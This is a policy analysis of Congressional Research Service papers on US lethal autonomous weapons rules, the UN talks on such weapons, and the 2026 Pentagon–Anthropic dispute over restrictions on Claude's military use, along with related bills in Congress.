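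The 2026 wording is probably the most accurate of the five, since it describes only what officials have confirmed and part of the arsenal is secret. It doesn't show that the United States has acquired LAWS. But Sayler's suggested questions for Congress also changed, and caution doesn't explain those changes as easily. The January 2025 Congressional Research Service version included the question of whether the country should "initiate or accelerate" its development of LAWS. In the 2026 version, the question is whether to "slow or accelerate" it, which implies that development has already begun. Sayler also removed the words "If the United States chooses to develop LAWS" from the question about weapons reviews. She may have been thinking of recent projects. Tan says that one of these, Project Whiplash, an effort to build autonomous armed jet skis, could eventually become fully autonomous.

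### Where the definitions strain

Horowitz and Kahn argue that autonomy is a matter of degree, which depends on how much discretion a weapon has in selecting and engaging targets. They write that people who use the same term may be imagining anything from a cruise missile that can navigate without GPS to a machine that decides for itself whom to kill. They think this confusion contributed to the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic.

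The radar munition supports their point, since a small change in its instructions moves it from one category to another. But DOD still needs some cutoff, because program managers have to decide whether to send each weapon to the senior officials. A spectrum might help those officials judge a weapon once they receive it, but it wouldn't establish which weapons to send.

Tan would keep the existing categories and clarify them. In his main example, a brigade sends a swarm of drones to attack a particular formation of tanks that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. The attack begins as semi-autonomous because the formation is a specific target group, but by the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. It is unclear whether the drones may then hunt for them one by one, or who would be responsible if they hit the wrong vehicles. A commander would get little help from the directive's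 examples of target groups, which all describe units that stay together. Sari raises the more basic problem that lawyers have no accepted account of what "selecting" a target involves.

Analysts also disagree about whether the rules should cover more than weapons. AI already helps commanders find and rank targets, but Horowitz and Kahn argue that such software is not a weapon system because people decide what to do with its suggestions. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the whole "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to hitting it, as a weapon system. Tan also wants the directive to address AI used in the steps before a strike. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, the House Armed Services Committee's defense bill for fiscal 2027 would require DOD to extend the directive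 to mission planning.

Horowitz and Kahn's distinction follows the directive, but the directive has a gap. If software proposes 50 targets and an officer approves them all within a minute, the missiles that hit them count as semi-autonomous because a person selected the targets. Neither the software nor the missiles would need the senior review, even though the software may have had far more influence over who died than the missiles' autonomy did.

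### Human judgment or human control?

Human Rights Watch called the 2023 directive an "inadequate response" to the ethical, legal and security risks of autonomous weapons. It and other campaigners want "meaningful human control" over the use of force. The laws of war require attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to avoid civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military gain. Supporters of human control argue that these judgments depend on conditions at the moment of attack. In the invented example, a family might take shelter beside a radar after the munition was launched. The operator who chose the valley could not have known this, and blaming that person for the deaths might be unfair.

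The US government replied in a 2018 white paper, quoted by Sayler, that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible because the right amount of human judgment differs between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions within one weapon. In another paper that year, it made the argument about precision that Sayler had reported at the hearing. That is a reasonable argument for allowing some of these weapons, especially in defense, but a weaker one against a minimum standard, since a rule could require human control over attacks near civilians while exempting missile defenses.

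Tan considers "meaningful human control" as ambiguous as the American phrase. He is right about the wording, but many supporters of human control still disagree with the US standard, under which decisions made before launch can be enough. They think such decisions are not enough for at least some attacks.

Sayler gives the US reply much more space than the objection. She quotes both white papers but covers the critics' concerns about operational risk, accountability and the laws of war in one sentence, without a quotation. Some imbalance is natural in a paper about US policy, but the primer never uses the phrase "meaningful human control," so a member of Congress who reads only this paper would not learn about the main alternative to the US standard.

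### Has DOD revised the directive since 2023?

No new version appears to be public. The 2023 rewrite lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart, the working group and DOD's ethical principles for AI, but Breaking Defense reported that it imposed no major new limits. Paul Scharre, Sayler's former co-author, led the group that drafted the original directive. In *NOTEWORTHY* (2023), he described the rewrite as the first major update since 2012.

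On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered another update in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He gave the secretary of defense until September 3 to issue it and required a review every year after that. He asked for rules that keep up with AI's abilities and respect the chain of command, but did not specify any change to the categories or approvals. Horowitz told Breaking Defense that there was "a lot more continuity here than change" and that DOD had already announced the revision.

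By early December there were no news reports that DOD had met the deadline. In mid-October, Horowitz and Kahn still linked to the 2023 text as the current policy. DOD must tell Congress about any change within 30 days, but it could do so without telling the public, so there may be an unpublished revision. Until one is published, Sayler's March 2026 primer describes the latest public rules.

### The talks at the United Nations

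Countries have discussed lethal autonomous weapon systems since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. In 2017, they replaced informal meetings with a formal group of governmental experts. Sayler wrote a separate primer on these talks, *International Discussions Concerning Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (IF11294). The January 2025 version of her main primer referred readers to it and included the question of whether the United States should support a ban, regulation, a political declaration or the status quo. The March 2026 version still summarizes the talks but omits the reference and the question.

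According to that summary, about 30 countries and 165 nongovernmental organizations want a preemptive ban, which the United States does not support. Sayler has used the same figures since at least November 2022. The United States has instead promoted a voluntary declaration on the responsible military use of AI, which 58 states had endorsed by November 2024. The UN talks work by consensus, so a few determined governments can block an agreement.

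Sayler's statement that no international definition exists now needs a small qualification. On September 4, 2026, the experts adopted a report with elements for a possible agreement, including a common description of LAWS. Under that description, at least one weapon and the technology "operating together" with it count as such a system if they can identify, select and engage a target, and cause loss of life, without intervention by their human operator. Horowitz and Kahn regard this as a characterization, not yet a definition. The description is narrower than the US category in one respect, because the US directive also covers non-lethal weapons.

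In other respects, it may be much broader. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Sari notes that earlier drafts referred to "functionally integrated" components, which excluded equipment that a weapon could work without, such as a weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The group's chair thought that the new wording meant much the same. Sari doubts this, since sensors and software in a modern network can work with a weapon in many changing combinations. Read literally, the text might include a sensor merely because it could contribute to an attack. The experts may therefore have unintentionally reached something like the wider definition that CSIS proposes.

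The convention's members met in Geneva from November 16 to 20 to decide what to do next. Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru had suggested 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years, leading to a draft treaty by 2028. A group of seven countries had wanted a draft in 2027. In late October, 163 countries had voted for a UN resolution on the subject, though they don't necessarily all support a ban.

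The members did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). They decided that the experts should keep drafting rules until 2028 and recommend whether those rules should be legally binding (the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, 2026, *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く*). For now, the decision places no new limit on the weapons DOD may approve under its own directive.

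## Do the reports affect what Congress decides?

Congress could set such limits by law. It has already passed several measures on subjects Sayler covers. Most require DOD to report to Congress, but their timing doesn't show whether her papers influenced them. The clearest recent case is DOD's dispute with Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Sayler published an Insight on the dispute two weeks after the government cut off the company. By then, some lawmakers were already calling for Congress to step in.

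### The dispute

US defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's contract terms for DOD always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not directly see how DOD used the model. While the limits were in place, DOD gave the company a top-secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

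That fall, DOD told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet be trusted to run autonomous weapons, where a mistake might be grave. He also argued that AI enables new kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address. Amodei repeatedly offered to help DOD move to another supplier.

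DOD mainly objected to a company having a say in military decisions. At a meeting on February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold "any veto power" over DOD. After reports that the military had used Claude in its January operation to capture President Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela, Anthropic reportedly asked how DOD was using its models. Sayler explained in the Congressional Research Service Insight that this also made officials fear the company might try to limit uses it disliked. Amodei replied publicly that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation.

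Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. He said that if it didn't, he would either declare it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. After Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could do no business with it. DOD then formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two procurement laws.

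### Two cases, two results

Because each law has its own route to court, Anthropic sued twice on March 9. In California, it challenged Trump's order, Hegseth's ban on contractors and the designation under the first law, Section 3252 of Title 10. It also asked the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit to review the designation under the second law, Section 4713 of Title 41.

The judge in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California temporarily blocked the government's actions on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. She found that officials had retaliated against the company for criticizing them publicly and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. DOD had argued that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude to suit its moral views. But by August DOD conceded that the technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which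 left only its distrust of the company. The judge also noted that DOD had kept negotiating with Anthropic after the designation, which it would be unlikely to do with a suspected saboteur. She left DOD free to choose another supplier.

The Washington judges gave more weight to military needs. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit's *Order* (2026), issued on April 8, left the second designation in effect while they considered the case. They accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, but thought it worse to make the military keep "an unwanted vendor of critical AI services" during a conflict. They also noted that DOD relied on Anthropic for regular updates to Claude.

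The same court upheld the designation on September 25, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Hegseth had not exceeded his authority under the statute or the Constitution, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably agree because it had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not decided whether to rehear the case by November 20.

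For now, DOD may remove Anthropic's products from its own systems but may not stop its contractors from doing other business with the company, according to the October 14 version of the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026).

### What Sayler gave Congress

Sayler's Insight first appeared on March 13, and she updated it on April 21. Its most useful sentence is that DOD "is not publicly known" to be using Claude, or any other leading general-purpose model, in autonomous weapons. As far as anyone outside DOD could tell, no such weapon was in use yet, so the two sides were arguing about what a contract should allow.

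Her summary of DOD's directive also helps explain the fight over "all lawful uses". Because the directive permits autonomous weapons, a promise to obey the law and DOD policy would not have given Anthropic the limit it wanted. Sayler did not make this connection herself.

Sayler's options for Congress would have different effects. Writing the directive into law would stop DOD from weakening it on its own, which became more important in June, when Trump ordered DOD to revise it. But the directive is permissive, so making it law would not have settled the dispute in Anthropic's favor. More notification would inform members of what DOD had done but would not prevent it. A limit on funds could block a use. Sayler mentioned funds for "certain use cases of AI models" as well as for weapons, so this option could also cover surveillance, although she otherwise hardly discussed that half of the dispute.

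The Insight offers no options on when DOD may declare an American company a security risk, which is the issue that went to court. A member of Congress who thought Hegseth had abused that power, or who wanted to confirm the power, would need another paper.

### Two mistakes

In both versions, Sayler wrote that Congress "has not legislated on the department's use of AI models or their reliability". That is wrong as written, because Congress had done both in the FY2026 NDAA, which became law in December 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), dated two weeks before Sayler's update, lists the provisions. Section 1532 prohibits DOD from using or buying AI from certain sources, including the Chinese company DeepSeek, unless the secretary grants a waiver. Section 1533 orders a team to develop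 a department-wide framework for assessing AI models, with performance standards and testing procedures. Section 1512 requires a security policy for all of DOD's AI, covering dangers such as corrupted training data and "jailbreaks", which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions.

Sayler may have meant that Congress had not decided what DOD may do with an AI model, or how reliable the model must be first. That narrower claim is reasonable, since Section 1532 concerns where a model comes from and Section 1533 leaves the standards to DOD. But Anthropic had argued that Claude was too unreliable for autonomous weapons, and Congress had just told DOD to write standards for judging how well models perform. Sayler's wording hides a useful oversight question that members could have asked, which is whether those standards would apply to a model inside a weapon.

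The second mistake was in the April update. Sayler wrote that the appeals court had denied Anthropic's motion on April 8, "thus undoing the lower court's injunction". The denial did not undo the injunction, which the Washington judges did not mention; they were considering the other designation, under the other law. Appeals from federal courts in California go to a different court, the Ninth Circuit. The government appealed there on April 2 but never asked for an emergency stay, and both sides later agreed to pause the appeal. On the evening of the Washington decision, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) correctly reported that the wider government ban remained blocked.

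The mistake is understandable, because DOD could still shut Anthropic out of its own contracts under the second designation. But the difference was large for the rest of the government, because the General Services Administration, which arranges purchasing for federal agencies, had put Anthropic back on its list of approved suppliers after the injunction. A member of Congress who relied on the April Insight would have thought Trump's ban was in force again throughout the government.

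### The other CRS paper

A second CRS paper on the dispute, *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026), received more press attention in the summer. It is not Sayler's work, though readers could easily assume it is. The first version, dated May 5, credits Laurie Harris, who wrote the deepfake primer with Sayler, and Clare Cho, a specialist in business policy. Legis1, a political news service, lists the same two authors for the July 31 version.

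Harris and Cho wrote about competition and innovation, and treated the two lawsuits separately from the start. They noted that the DOD contract was small compared with Anthropic's revenue, then running at over $30 billion a year, but that nobody knew how many of the company's business customers also worked for the government. Later versions cover another dispute in June, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The company shut off both models for everyone until the department lifted the order 18 days later.

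They suggested options missing from Sayler's list. Congress could examine the extent of DOD's power to designate a company, consider legislation on sensitive uses of AI such as public surveillance, or wait for the courts.

The two papers show how much an author's specialty affects what Congress hears. Sayler, who covers weapons, treated the dispute as a question about weapons, while Harris and Cho treated it as a question about a market. Neither approach favors a party, but an office that read only Sayler's paper would have a different idea of what there was to decide than one that read only Harris and Cho's.

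Updates also let CRS correct its errors. In May, Harris and Cho dated a British report on AI safety to December 2024. By October, CRS had changed the date to December 2025.

### What Congress has done

Congress has used the annual defense law to require more information about autonomous weapons in three successive years:

- Section 251 of the FY2024 NDAA requires DOD to notify the defense committees within 30 days of any change to the directive, and to explain it.
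- Section 1066 of the FY2025 NDAA requires a yearly report, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of LAWS.
- Section 1061 of the FY2026 NDAA requires notice when DOD waives the directive's senior review.

None of these provisions stops DOD from building or using a weapon. But the defense committees may have learned from the yearly report whether the United States has LAWS, a question Sayler does not answer in the public primer.

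Sayler described the first two provisions in her Insight but left out Section 1061 both times. The omission matters because one of her options was to require more notification, and without Section 1061, readers could not tell how much DOD already had to disclose.

Several bills would go further. The April Congressional Research Service Insight cites three by number. Two are the House and Senate versions of a 2023 proposal to keep AI from launching nuclear weapons without meaningful human control, and the third, S. 4113, dates from the current Congress. In its article on the July paper, MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, described three Senate proposals:

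- Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act would prohibit DOD from using AI to authorize a nuclear launch, to carry out lethal drone strikes without explicit human authorization, or for mass surveillance.
- Adam Schiff's Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act would give a designated human commander the final say over any use of force with autonomous or semi-autonomous AI weapons.
- Kirsten Gillibrand's Secure and Accountable Military AI Act would restrict DOD's use of AI for domestic surveillance, nuclear weapons and fully autonomous weapons.

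The Slotkin and Gillibrand bills deal with both of the uses that Anthropic refused to allow. They would put the limits in law, binding DOD whichever company supplied the model. Because elected lawmakers would be setting the limits, the bills would also address Hegseth's complaint about a vendor's veto, but they would not satisfy an official who thinks the limits themselves are unwise.

Schiff's bill might conflict with the directive. The bill would require more than DOD's standard of human judgment does if "final authority" means approving each target, but would change little if it means only the decision to launch.

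The FY2027 NDAA is a more likely route than a separate bill, because Congress passes a defense authorization law every year. The House Armed Services Committee's plan to extend the directive to mission planning goes beyond anything in Sayler's Insight. House and Senate negotiators often change or drop committee provisions when they settle on a final text.

### Did Sayler's papers have any influence?

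Some of these measures resemble questions Sayler had raised. By January 2025, Sayler had asked in her primer whether the reviews of autonomous weapons were sufficient, and that December Congress required notice when the senior review was waived. The timing fits the idea that she prompted the law, but it fits just as well if a staff member found the waiver by reading the directive, or heard about it from a campaign group, a former official or DOD itself.

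Sometimes the same event prompts both the paper and the law. After DOD rewrote the directive in January 2023, Sayler revised her primer by May, and Congress required notice of future changes in December. Both were probably reacting to DOD. CRS also chooses some subjects because members are already asking about them, so Congress's interest comes before the paper. For example, sponsors had already written the bills that Sayler listed in April.

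Sayler pointed out in November 2020 that AI had no official definition. Congress enacted one less than two months later, but the timing doesn't show that Sayler influenced the decision, because lawmakers had introduced the underlying bill in March 2020.

Congress has acted less on the larger questions in her primer. None of the three reporting provisions settles whether the United States should develop LAWS faster or support an international ban. Congress would probably have started with the least controversial items even without her list, because members who disagree about a weapon can often still agree to ask for a report on it.

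Better evidence would connect a particular paper to a particular decision. A committee might cite Sayler in its report when explaining why it added a provision, or a member might quote her in a letter to DOD and then sponsor a bill on the same point. Even then, the member might have made the decision first and looked for a neutral source afterwards. A lack of citations would also prove little, since a staff member who takes an idea from a two-page primer doesn't have to credit it.

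The 2020 Helsinki Commission hearing is direct but weaker evidence. It shows that members thought Sayler worth consulting, but not that anyone voted differently afterwards. Members also have sources other than CRS. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* quotes Hegseth telling lawmakers that his decision rested partly on DOD's own risk analysis. Members could compare that account with Anthropic's public statements and, later, with the court rulings.

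The CRS work most likely to change a bill is confidential. Suppose that in 2025 a committee aide had asked Sayler how often DOD waived its senior review, learned from her memo that Congress had no way of knowing, and drafted Section 1061 in response. Her memo would have shaped the law, but the public would see only the finished section and a primer that didn't mention her role in it, just as they would if no one had consulted her.
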